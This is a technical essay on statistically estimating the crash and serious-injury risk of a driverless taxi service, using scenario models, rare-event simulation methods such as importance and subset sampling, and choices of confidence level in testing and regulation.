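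A situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another that handles it badly, so Op den Camp and colleagues call it a common misconception that only situations that look dangerous need to be modelled. A learned system might fail to recognise a parked lorry that any human driver would pass easily. The company could save effort by leaving out routine situations, but it could then miss failures like this one.

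### Dependence, tails and missing events

TNO's larger database holds 6,316 cut-ins from more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km. In both the Dutch and the German recordings, cut-ins occurred about once every 16 km. The most common time gap at the start of the lane change was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany. The German sample contained only 161 cut-ins, so Op den Camp and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this difference.

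They also found that drivers who cut in close tend to move across more slowly, and that the gap then closes less quickly. A model that drew the gap and the speeds independently would produce too many close, fast cut-ins and overstate the risk. In other cases, assuming independence understates the risk. Suppose it rains heavily in 5% of hours and cyclists are hard to see in 5% of hours. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.25% of hours. If the rain causes the poor visibility, they coincide in close to 5% of hours, nearly 20 times as often.

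Capturing these relationships takes a lot of data. If an analyst divides each of four parameters into ten ranges, there are 10,000 possible combinations, so even several thousand recorded cut-ins would leave most of them empty. The analyst must smooth the data to fill the gaps. TNO's usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves. For a single parameter, the estimated density at x is

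p(x) = (1/Nh) Σⱼ K((x − xⱼ)/h),

where x₁ to x_N are the recorded values, K is the bell curve and h sets its width.

The width matters little except at the edges of the data, where the crashes are. Suppose the shortest recorded gap is 5 metres, and the taxi crashes only when the gap is below 2 metres. A bell curve centred on that shortest gap with a width (standard deviation) of 1 metre puts 0.13% of its probability below 2 metres. With a width of 2 metres, it puts 6.7% there, about 50 times as much. The analyst can't check which width is right, because the recordings contain no crashes or near-crashes.

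*Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) uses 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways and simulates how a model of a driver would respond. It fits the distribution of cut-ins once with bell curves and once with normalizing flows, in which a neural network learns to reshape a simple distribution until it matches the data. The estimated collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with the bell curves.

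The flows fitted the data better overall. For the most extreme cut-ins, the bell curves did better with little data, and the two methods did about equally well with more. De Gelder and colleagues (2025) had no true collision rate to compare with, so they could not tell which estimate was closer. More simulations would not have settled this, because the methods gave different estimates of how often dangerous cut-ins occur in traffic. If the taxi company's estimate were 40 times too low for this reason, its true rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or 20 times the threshold.

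Smoothing cannot produce a kind of event that the recordings lack, such as a child running out from behind a bus, although it can produce shorter gaps than any recorded. If an event never occurs in 110,000 km (about 68,000 miles), the formula for a failure-free test shows with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once every 23,000 miles. If the taxi would crash in 1% of such events, and a tenth of those crashes would cause serious injury, the missing event could add up to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile and nearly double the company's estimate.

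Op den Camp and de Gelder would fill such gaps with scenarios from crash databases and expert knowledge. These scenarios help the company decide what to simulate, but they are less useful for estimating how often they occur. A crash database records the children drivers hit, but not the far larger number they saw in time.

### Encounter models in aviation

Aviation engineers have used models of this kind since the 1980s to test systems that prevent mid-air collisions. The current system on airliners, TCAS, detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers test TCAS and its designated successor, ACAS X.

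An encounter model describes how two aircraft behave when they come close together. For ACAS X, engineers built such models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They extracted the encounters, then fitted one statistical network to the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and another to how these change from moment to moment. The networks preserve relationships between variables, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes. Some models generate the two flight paths together, because an air traffic controller may be directing both aircraft.

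Collisions are so rare that engineers count near mid-air collisions instead, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these is thought to be an actual collision. The standard measure of performance is

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) ÷ P(near collision without it).

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a lower ratio is better. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both do, which correspond to ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) uses a ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X, but this is an input to a simulation of air taxi traffic, not a test result.

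The ratio can hide new dangers, since an instruction to climb may send an aircraft towards another that it would otherwise have missed. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of how well pilots avoid aircraft they can see, therefore splits the ratio into an unresolved part, for near collisions that would have happened anyway, and an induced part, for those that the avoidance manoeuvre created. The ratio is also relative, so to turn it into collisions per flight hour, an analyst needs the rate of near collisions without the system and the share of near collisions that are real collisions.

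The standard versions of ACAS X are not learned systems. ACAS Xa, for airliners, Xu and sXu, for drones, and Xr, for helicopters, choose instructions from a table of penalties. Engineers compute the table by working backwards from a collision, finding the instruction with the lowest expected penalty at each earlier moment. The penalty is very high for a collision and small for an unnecessary alert. Researchers have compressed the table into neural networks and tried replacing it with reinforcement learning, but Katz and colleagues describe these approaches as research and expect that certifying them will require new procedures.

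Encounter models can still be used to test learned components. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) used one to compare neural networks that detect other aircraft. In every simulated encounter, the two aircraft would have nearly collided if neither had reacted. Training a network on more situations where a missed detection is dangerous reduced near collisions by 33%.

Aviation also shows how such estimates go wrong. The factor of 62 assumes that both crews follow their instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed the air traffic controller instead, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS also relied on assumptions about traffic density that suited the 1990s, and it gave more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic increased. For new kinds of aircraft, engineers may have no radar data and must rely on expert judgement. Some test sets do not represent normal traffic.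 *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) used one built specifically to test encounters with a hovering aircraft. A risk ratio from such a set measures performance in those encounters and should not be used as an estimate for ordinary flight.

### Injury risk curves

Nearly every mid-air collision is catastrophic, but most car crashes are not, so the taxi company also has to estimate how badly its crashes would hurt people. It could simulate the human body in each crash. A simpler method is an injury risk curve, a formula fitted to past crashes that gives the chance of a stated injury. The usual input is Δv, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash, and the usual form is

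P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bΔv)).

With invented values of a = −6 and b = 0.1 per km/h, the chance of injury is about 2% for a velocity change of 20 km/h, 12% for 40 km/h and 50% for 60 km/h. Suppose a taxi runs into the back of a car half its weight while travelling 60 km/h faster, and the two stay in contact. The taxi's velocity changes by 20 km/h and the car's by 40 km/h, so the people in the car are more than six times as likely to be injured. The company must therefore apply the curve to everyone in the crash, not only to its own passengers.

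Injury risk also depends on the direction of the impact, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a method that accounts for how the vehicles collide as well as the change in velocity. Other injury risk curves include the occupants' age, seat belts, airbags and seating positions. De Gelder and colleagues (2021) used a curve fitted to 1,406 rear-end crashes and assumed that both cars weighed the same and that everyone wore a seat belt. As printed, their formula predicts that people with seat belts are about 3.5 times as likely to be injured as people without. This is probably a sign error, and a company that copied the formula unchecked would carry the error into its own estimate.

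A curve for car occupants does not work for pedestrians. A car barely slows when it hits a person, so its Δv is close to zero however badly the person is hurt. The company needs a separate curve that uses impact speed. The outcome will also depend on the pedestrian's age, which part of the car hits them and how they land. Pedestrians and cyclists account for most of the harm in the company's table, so the total is especially sensitive to errors in this curve.

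Events after the impact are even harder to include. TNO's simulations end when the vehicles collide, so they omit second collisions and cases where a car drives on with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Injury curves reflect some of this later harm because they are based on injuries in real crashes. But those crashes involved human drivers, who usually notice that they have hit someone and stop. A learned system may not, and the company would have to simulate the moments after impact to find out.

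### How the taxi changes the traffic around it

The recorded frequencies describe traffic around the people who made the recordings. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises TNO's method for this reason, since how often a situation arises depends on the system that is driving. Other cars are more likely to cut in front of a taxi that leaves a long gap. A taxi that brakes for harmless objects, such as plastic bags, will have more conflicts with the cars behind it. TNO's simulated cut-ins also keep the other car at a constant speed, whereas a real driver might speed up on seeing the taxi approach.

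The taxi company can reduce this problem by counting conflicts during its own test drives, with operators on board. At one conflict per 1,000 miles, 100,000 test miles would produce about 100 conflicts. If the conflicts arise independently, that is enough to estimate their overall frequency to within about 20%. But only about five would involve a pedestrian or cyclist, so the margin of error on the frequency of those conflicts would be nearly 90%. Because those conflicts matter most, the company would still have to rely partly on recordings of human driving to estimate how often they occur.

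A count from a few test cars may also go out of date once many taxis are on the road. If other drivers learn that the taxis always give way, they may cut in front more often.

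## Estimating rare failures in simulation

The taxi company's forecast of 5 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile relies on a crash probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per conflict, which has to be estimated in simulation. At that probability, only about one in 2,000 simulated conflicts ends in a crash, so the estimate requires many runs. Several sampling methods reduce the number needed, but each can fail in a different way.

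### Plain random sampling

The simplest method is to draw conflicts at random from the operational scenario distribution, simulate them, and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. If the true crash probability is p and the company makes N independent runs, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth), as a share of p, is

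relative standard error ≈ √((1 − p) / (pN)).

When the crash probability p is small, the relative standard error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of crashes. With p = 5 × 10⁻⁴, an error of 10% requires about 200,000 runs, which would contain about 100 crashes. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Simulating only conflicts makes the 200,000 runs practical. If each run lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs in real time, they take 23 days on one computer and less than six hours on 100. In ordinary driving, the company's taxi would crash about once in 2 million miles, so the company would have to simulate 200 million miles to see 100 crashes.

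The error in the serious-injury rate is larger, at about 12%. Only 30 of the 100 expected crashes involve a pedestrian or cyclist, but they account for 60% of the serious injuries. The company could simulate another 23,000 conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, estimate the crash probability separately for each type of conflict, and combine the results by weighting each type by its real frequency. This would reduce the error to about 8%, whereas 23,000 more runs drawn at random would leave it close to 12%.

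He and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by proving mathematically that the system is safe in some scenarios and sampling only the rest. If the company could prove that its taxi never crashes in 90% of conflicts, the crash probability in the remaining 10% would be 5 × 10⁻³, and 20,000 runs would be enough. They acknowledge that such proofs are very hard for systems that rely on large neural networks.

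### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and weighting the results to undo the distortion. The company replaces the operational scenario distribution, P, with a sampling distribution, Q, that produces more dangerous conflicts. It draws each scenario x from Q, simulates it, and gives it the weight P(x)/Q(x). A scenario that comes up ten times as often in the simulation as in reality therefore counts for a tenth. The estimated crash probability is the total weight of the crashes divided by the number of runs:

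p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where I is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 for any other.

In this invented case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 2% of pedestrian conflicts and is visible throughout in the other 98%. The company runs 10,000 simulations, half of each kind.

| | Hidden pedestrian | Visible pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real conflicts | 2% | 98% |
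| Share of simulated runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 |
| Crashes in 5,000 runs | 750 | 0 |
| Weighted crashes | 30 | 0 |

The taxi crashes in 7.5% of the runs, but the weighted estimate is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 3 × 10⁻³. Its standard error is about 3.5% of the estimate, compared with 18% for 10,000 runs of plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 270,000 runs to be as precise.

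The best possible Q would produce only crashes, in proportion to how often each occurs in reality. Every weight would then equal the crash probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the crash probability, so they approximate it with the cross-entropy method. The method simulates a batch of scenarios, shifts Q towards the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and repeats. A new sample from the final Q then gives the estimate.

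O'Kelly and colleagues tested an end-to-end driving system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, on a simulated multi-lane highway. Other neural networks, trained to imitate drivers in US government traffic recordings, drove the surrounding cars. The researchers measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the run, which is the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept moving as they were. Their method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as plain sampling.

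Importance sampling becomes unstable when a scenario involves many random choices, because a run's weight is the product of the weights for each choice. If Q makes each of 50 choices 20% more likely than in reality, the run's weight is 1.2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. O'Kelly and colleagues limited the range of the search and calculated the weights as logarithms. Logarithms prevent numerical errors, but a few heavily weighted runs can still dominate the estimate.

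*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by changing the traffic only at chosen moments. The surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time, and a neural network selects when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The network learns by trial and error, with a reward that increases as the variance of the final estimate falls. Since most driving is uneventful, Feng and colleagues trained it only on moments when a crash was possible. In a related test, where a network was trained simply to cause crashes, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the data made no progress.

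In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives in natural traffic and in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of drives in the hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the hostile traffic gave the same crash rate as natural traffic. To reduce the margin of error to 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million drives and the new method needed an average of 91,000. They report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across all their experiments.

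The agreement between the two crash rates is weaker evidence than the number of drives suggests. The 234 million drives in natural traffic would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the rate calculated from them has a margin of error of roughly a third. Feng and colleagues also found that training the network a different way led it to underestimate the crash rate. They noticed the error by comparing its estimate with the results from natural traffic, which a company using the method to avoid hundreds of millions of runs would not have.

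They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, but these experiments covered only cars.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, sets out the algorithm. Applied to the taxi, it works like this:

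1. The company simulates 1,000 random conflicts, ranks them by how close the taxi came to crashing, and keeps the closest 100.
2. It makes small random changes to these 100, such as shortening a gap, and simulates the new versions. It rejects any version that is less dangerous than the cut-off, and continues until it has 1,000 runs at this level. The rule for making changes keeps the scenarios in their real proportions within the dangerous group.
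3. It keeps the closest 100 of these and repeats the process until a large share of the runs are crashes.

If half the runs end in a crash after three rounds of selection, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and it takes 3,700 runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, compared with 74% for plain sampling with the same number of runs. The real error is larger because many of the runs are variations on the same few conflicts.

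Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used subset simulation to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. OpenPilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images and conventional control software to plan the car's path. In each simulation, it drove on a highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds, in varying weather. The researchers counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so their failures include some near misses.

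In simulation, OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues checked this against about 160,000 runs of plain sampling, which would contain only about 16 failures at that rate. The figure is not a crash rate for real roads, because the simulator didn't model the radar that most cars with OpenPilot use, and the tests left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention.

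Subset simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten for the rarest events, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures they had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about 100-fold compared with plain sampling, even after counting the runs spent on the search.

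If the same cut-off applied to the taxi company, plain sampling would be better for pedestrian conflicts, where the taxi crashes 3 times in 1,000. Subset simulation might save runs for conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where the taxi crashes 2.5 times in 10,000.

Importance sampling works well when the company knows roughly which scenarios are dangerous and can calculate how likely each one is. Subset simulation is better suited to cases where scenarios have many parameters and the company knows little about where the failures are, because it needs no weights. However, it has to finish each round before starting the next, so it benefits less from running on many computers. It can also miss a kind of failure that small changes to the surviving runs cannot reach.

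### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates how often events more extreme than any in the data will occur. Engineers use it to estimate how often the sea will overtop a wall. To apply it to driving, an analyst needs a threat metric, a number that rises as a crash gets closer and has a known value at which the crash happens or becomes unavoidable. One such metric is the brake threat number, the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum braking the car can achieve. When it equals 1, full braking can only just prevent the crash.

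The analyst keeps only the events in which the metric exceeds a threshold u and fits a curve to them:

P(X > x) = ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ζ is the share of events above the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly more extreme events become rarer.

The result is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. Suppose the brake threat number exceeds 0.5 in 5% of the taxi's conflicts and σ is 0.1. The probability of reaching 1 is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ if ξ is −0.1, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ if it is close to 0, and 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ if it is 0.1. With 100 conflicts above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could barely distinguish these cases, even though the highest probability is 18 times the lowest.

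Åsljung applied the method to 250,000 km of recorded human driving and compared the results with crash statistics. The brake threat number gave credible estimates and worked better than time to collision. But when he fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average. He attributes this to the fact that they were trained test drivers. That is plausible, but a poor fit could produce the same result.

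The choice of metric matters less in subset simulation, which uses the metric only to rank runs. Åsljung tested several metrics on a simulated adaptive cruise control responding to cars cutting in, and all gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate. The metric can still change what counts as a failure. In his simulations, he counted four times as many failures with a metric that assumed constant acceleration as with one calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion.

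Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late. But a learned system may brake in time for every pedestrian it detects and not at all for one it doesn't, in which case its near misses reveal little about its crashes. He and colleagues also warn that the theory's assumptions may not hold in most practical cases. The method is most useful for driving on real roads, where near misses are the only plentiful data. In simulation, the company can produce crashes, so it has less reason to extrapolate.

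### Newer systems and learned simulators

All these experiments used software from 2023 or earlier, so their failure rates don't describe current products. The sampling methods should still work on newer end-to-end systems because they treat the driving system as a black box. But a system that drives from camera images needs a simulator that produces realistic images, and each run takes more computing, so methods that need fewer runs are more valuable for these systems.

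The simulator may itself be a learned system. He and colleagues propose modelling the environment with generative AI, including world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop, but they report no experiments with this approach. Importance sampling requires the probability of each scenario, and some generative models cannot calculate this for the scenes they produce. A tester can instead change the random numbers that go into the model, since their distribution is known. Sampling for dangerous scenes will also push a learned simulator towards situations that were rare in its training data, where its predictions are hardest to trust.

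### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Many simulation tools look for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adversarial search, an algorithm changes a scenario until the car crashes. In fuzzing, it makes many small variations on existing tests. Norden and colleagues note that an algorithm looking for any failure often returns exotic scenarios that are of little help in deciding what to fix. Without the weights, the crash rate in Feng and colleagues' hostile traffic would overstate risk on the road by a factor of about 20,000.

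The failures that Norden and colleagues found in OpenPilot fell into four groups, depending on whether there was rain or direct sunlight and whether the cars were travelling at similar speeds. When sunlight blinded the camera, the vision system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. Testing either the vision system or the planning software alone would not have revealed the problem.

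A developer can divide the operational design domain into categories of scenarios and test each one, but Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the risk remains unknown even after complete coverage. The boundaries between categories are partly arbitrary, and a car that passes one test in a category may fail another. To estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how often each category occurs and how often the car fails within it.

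Zhao and colleagues also ask whether scenario-based testing improves safety more than mile-based testing, which samples situations at random from ordinary driving. In their simplest model, a single fault causes failures in a share q of real scenarios, and the developer fixes the fault if a test reveals it. The expected failure probability is then q(1 − q)ᵗ after t mile-based tests, or q(1 − d)ᵗ after t scenario-based tests that each find the fault with probability d. Scenario-based testing is better in this model only if d is greater than q, meaning that its chosen scenarios trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

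In their other example, a fault affects only one type of scenario. For the taxi, 3,000 random conflicts would include about 150 with pedestrians or cyclists and 2,400 with a vehicle ahead or cutting in. A scenario-based test might instead use 1,000 of each of the three types. The table shows the chance of finding a fault that causes a crash in 1 of every 1,000 conflicts of one type.

| Fault affects conflicts with | 3,000 random conflicts | 1,000 conflicts of each type |
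|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian or cyclist | 14% | 63% |
| A vehicle ahead or cutting in | 91% | 63% |

Neither method is always better. The fault involving vehicles would cause 16 times as many crashes and twice as many serious injuries as the one involving pedestrians and cyclists. Zhao and colleagues also assume that a repair removes the fault and adds no others, which may not hold for a learned system after retraining.

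### How estimates go wrong

An importance sampling estimate can depend almost entirely on a few runs. Suppose the taxi also crashes in one in a thousand conflicts with visible pedestrians, so that its true crash probability in pedestrian conflicts is about 4 × 10⁻³. The earlier test would then have about five crashes with visible pedestrians, each with 49 times the weight of a crash with a hidden one. These five, out of 755 crashes in total, would supply a quarter of the estimate and nearly all of its sampling error. The company can detect this by calculating the effective number of crashes, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each crash, which is only 78 in this example. It can also check how much the estimate changes when it removes the run with the largest weight.

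A sampling distribution that leaves out a kind of failure is more dangerous because the estimate looks precise. If the company used hidden pedestrians in 99.9% of its 10,000 runs, only about ten runs would have a visible pedestrian, and there would be a 99% chance that none of those crashed. The company would then report about 3 × 10⁻³ with an apparent error of 2.4%, although the true figure is a third higher. In the other 1% of such tests, each of 10,000 runs, a single crash with a visible pedestrian would raise the estimate to about 0.1. The method is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions), but almost every estimate would be wrong.

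To check for failures the search missed, the company should reserve some runs for plain random sampling. If 30,000 random conflicts contain no new kind of crash, the total probability of all such crashes is below 1 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, by the formula for a failure-free test. The company can also repeat the search from different starting points, or plant a known fault in the software and see whether the search finds it.

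Stopping tests too early increases the chance of missing a kind of failure. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated an algorithm that chose which routes and times of day to test next, using a month of recorded driving. It reached the required accuracy after 100 tests, compared with 564 for random choices. But its estimation error jumped whenever it moved to a group of routes it had not tried. Arief and colleagues call results that apply only to the conditions tested so far "local confidence", and set a minimum number of tests to guard against it.

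The measure of danger can also steer a search away from failures. Åsljung recommends a metric that registers some threat in every situation that could lead to a crash and is comparable across types of situation. A metric that measures only the threat from the vehicle ahead would not register a cyclist approaching from the side, so subset simulation would discard runs with that cyclist in the first round. An analyst can check a metric by repeating the estimate with a different one, or by making small changes to a sample of runs it ranks as dangerous and a sample it ranks as safe. If the runs ranked as safe turn into crashes about as often as the others, the metric is a poor guide for the search.

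Developers can also tune a system to its tests. Norden and colleagues warn that repeatedly using a small, fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting, where the system does well on those scenarios but not on others. To avoid this, testers should draw new scenarios after the software is frozen and keep them from the developers. If the taxi crashed in 40 of 200,000 familiar conflicts and 100 of 200,000 new ones, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the company should use the higher figure. If developers then used the new scenarios to fix the software, those scenarios would become another training set, and the next version would need a new test set.

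A sampling distribution designed for one version of the software may also miss the next version's failures. Feng and colleagues obtained an accurate estimate when they used the same hostile traffic on a second driving model without retraining. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that such reuse usually works.

### The taxi company's estimate

The company uses plain sampling for its main estimate because it can run enough simulations and others can easily check the result. It freezes the software and simulates 200,000 new conflicts. The taxi crashes in 100 of them: 40 with a vehicle ahead or cutting in, 30 with a crossing or turning vehicle, and 30 with a pedestrian or cyclist. The estimated crash probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The company also uses importance sampling in a separate search for kinds of crash that the random conflicts may have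 missed.

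## Choosing a confidence level and the amount of evidence

The taxi company's forecast of 5 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile is half its acceptance threshold. But the forecast is based on 100 crashes in 200,000 simulated conflicts, and another sample of the same size, drawn in the same way, could easily have produced 90 or 110. The company has to allow for this chance variation before it compares the forecast with the threshold.

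Suppose a rival simulates only 2,000 conflicts and its car crashes once. If everything else is the same, its forecast is also 5 × 10⁻⁸. But a car exactly at the threshold, which would crash in one conflict in 1,000 on average, would crash at most once in 2,000 conflicts 41% of the time. The rival therefore has very little evidence that its car is safe enough, even though its forecast is the same as the taxi company's.

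The usual way to allow for luck is to compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound, a value computed so that, over repeated tests, it lies at or above the true rate a stated share of the time, such as 95%. The rival's 95% bound is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the threshold. The taxi company's crash probability has a standard error of 10%, and a normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the truth only 5% of the time. Its bound is therefore

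5 × 10⁻⁸ × (1 + 1.645 × 0.10) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

This calculation treats the share of crashes that cause serious injury as fixed. If the company also allows for random variation in the mix of crash types in its sample, the error is 12% and the bound is 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is well below the threshold in both cases.

### What 95% confidence means

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" can mean two very different things. In the classical sense, which the failure-free test uses, it means that an unsafe system would pass at most 5% of the time. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. 95% confidence then means a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

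People often read a classical confidence level as if it were the Bayesian probability that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator requires 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash, to show with 95% confidence that a service's crash rate is below a threshold. A service just above the threshold passes about 5% of the time, and one with half the threshold rate passes about 22% of the time. If applicants are split evenly between these two kinds, 18% of those that pass are unsafe. If nine in ten applicants are unsafe, two-thirds of those that pass are unsafe. The test is the same in both cases, so the regulator can't infer from its confidence level how likely a particular service is to be safe.

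### Miles needed at each level

The table lists the distances given by the formula for a failure-free test with a threshold of 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile. The last column shows how often a service with half that crash rate would have at least one crash and so fail the test.

| Confidence level | Miles needed with no serious-injury crash | Miles needed with one | Chance that a service twice as safe as required fails the zero-crash test |
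|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 million | 24 million | 45% |
| 90% | 23 million | 39 million | 68% |
| 95% | 30 million | 47 million | 78% |
| 99% | 46 million | 66 million | 90% |

All these levels are one-sided, since the company only needs to know that the crash rate is not too high. Many published results give a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is a one-sided bound at 97.5%. A zero-crash test at 97.5% takes 37 million miles, so a company that reports a bound should state whether it is one-sided or the upper end of a two-sided interval.

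### Levels in standards and regulations

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses 70% confidence in its proven-in-use argument, which lets a manufacturer reuse a component based on its service record. For the most safety-critical components, the manufacturer must show a rate below one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours, which takes about 1.2 billion hours of use without such an incident. The component and its use must also have stayed essentially the same, so a retrained model would have trouble qualifying.

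IEC 61508 also allows proven-in-use arguments. Its guidance on software with a service history states how much failure-free operation is needed for 95% and 99% confidence. The standard accepts 70% confidence for hardware failure rates.

Studies of vehicle safety mostly use a 95% confidence level, including those by Kalra and Paddock and by Zhao and colleagues. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* uses the equivalent 5% significance level. This is a statistical convention, and none of these studies derives it from the harm a wrong decision would cause.

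Neither of the main regulations for driverless vehicles appears to prescribe a confidence level. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to report the uncertainty of its results, but its provisions on acceptable risk do not specify how certain those results must be. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research service, says that the regulation defines no specific criterion, metric or approach.

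UN Regulation No. 185 relies more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the parallel global regulation has no single performance metric either. In practice, the manufacturer proposes a confidence level and must persuade the approval authority that it is high enough.

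### When safe systems fail the test

A service twice as safe as required fails the 30-million-mile test 78% of the time. The company could make such false refusals rarer by driving further and allowing some crashes. If it drove 194 million miles and accepted up to 12 serious-injury crashes, a service at the threshold would still pass only 5% of the time, but one twice as safe would pass about 80% of the time. Driving 194 million miles would take a fleet of 100 cars nearly nine years.

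A regulator could instead reverse the burden of proof. *Pass-Fail Criteria* compares a test that presumes the system unsafe until the data show otherwise with one that presumes it safe. Its example is a limit of 10⁻⁷ severe outcomes per simulated run, tested with 10 million runs. Even with no severe outcomes, the developer can't show that the system meets the limit, because a system exactly at the limit would have a clean record 37% of the time. With two, the regulator can't show that it exceeds the limit, because a system at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time. (The paper gives 18%, which is the chance of exactly two.)

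A test with zero to three severe outcomes proves the system neither safe nor unsafe. A regulator would then approve the system if it presumed safety and refuse it if it presumed danger. *Pass-Fail Criteria* notes that failing to prove a vehicle unsafe is different from proving it safe. Presuming safety also rewards a developer for testing less, since a short test rarely proves a system unsafe.

The right confidence level depends partly on how many people a mistake would affect. Suppose a service passes even though its true rate of serious-injury crashes is twice the threshold. Compared with a fleet of the same size at the threshold, it would have about two more of these crashes a year with 100 cars and about 220 more with 10,000. A company might reasonably accept 90% confidence for a small fleet that it can withdraw in a day, but require 99% before a national launch.

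### Testing again after a failure

A 5% chance of passing an unsafe system applies to one test of one version. Suppose the company develops 14 versions in turn, all just above the threshold, and puts each through a new 30-million-mile test. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

If the company releases the first version that passes, it is more likely than not to release an unsafe one. To keep the overall chance of that at 5%, it could divide the 5% among the 14 tests, but each version would then need 56 million clean miles.

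Extending a test after a crash has a similar effect. Suppose the company plans to drive 30 million miles, has one crash, and continues to 47 million, the distance needed with one crash. A service at the threshold now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the company restarted the count after every crash, even a service at the threshold would eventually drive 30 million miles without one, after an average of about 190 million miles in total.

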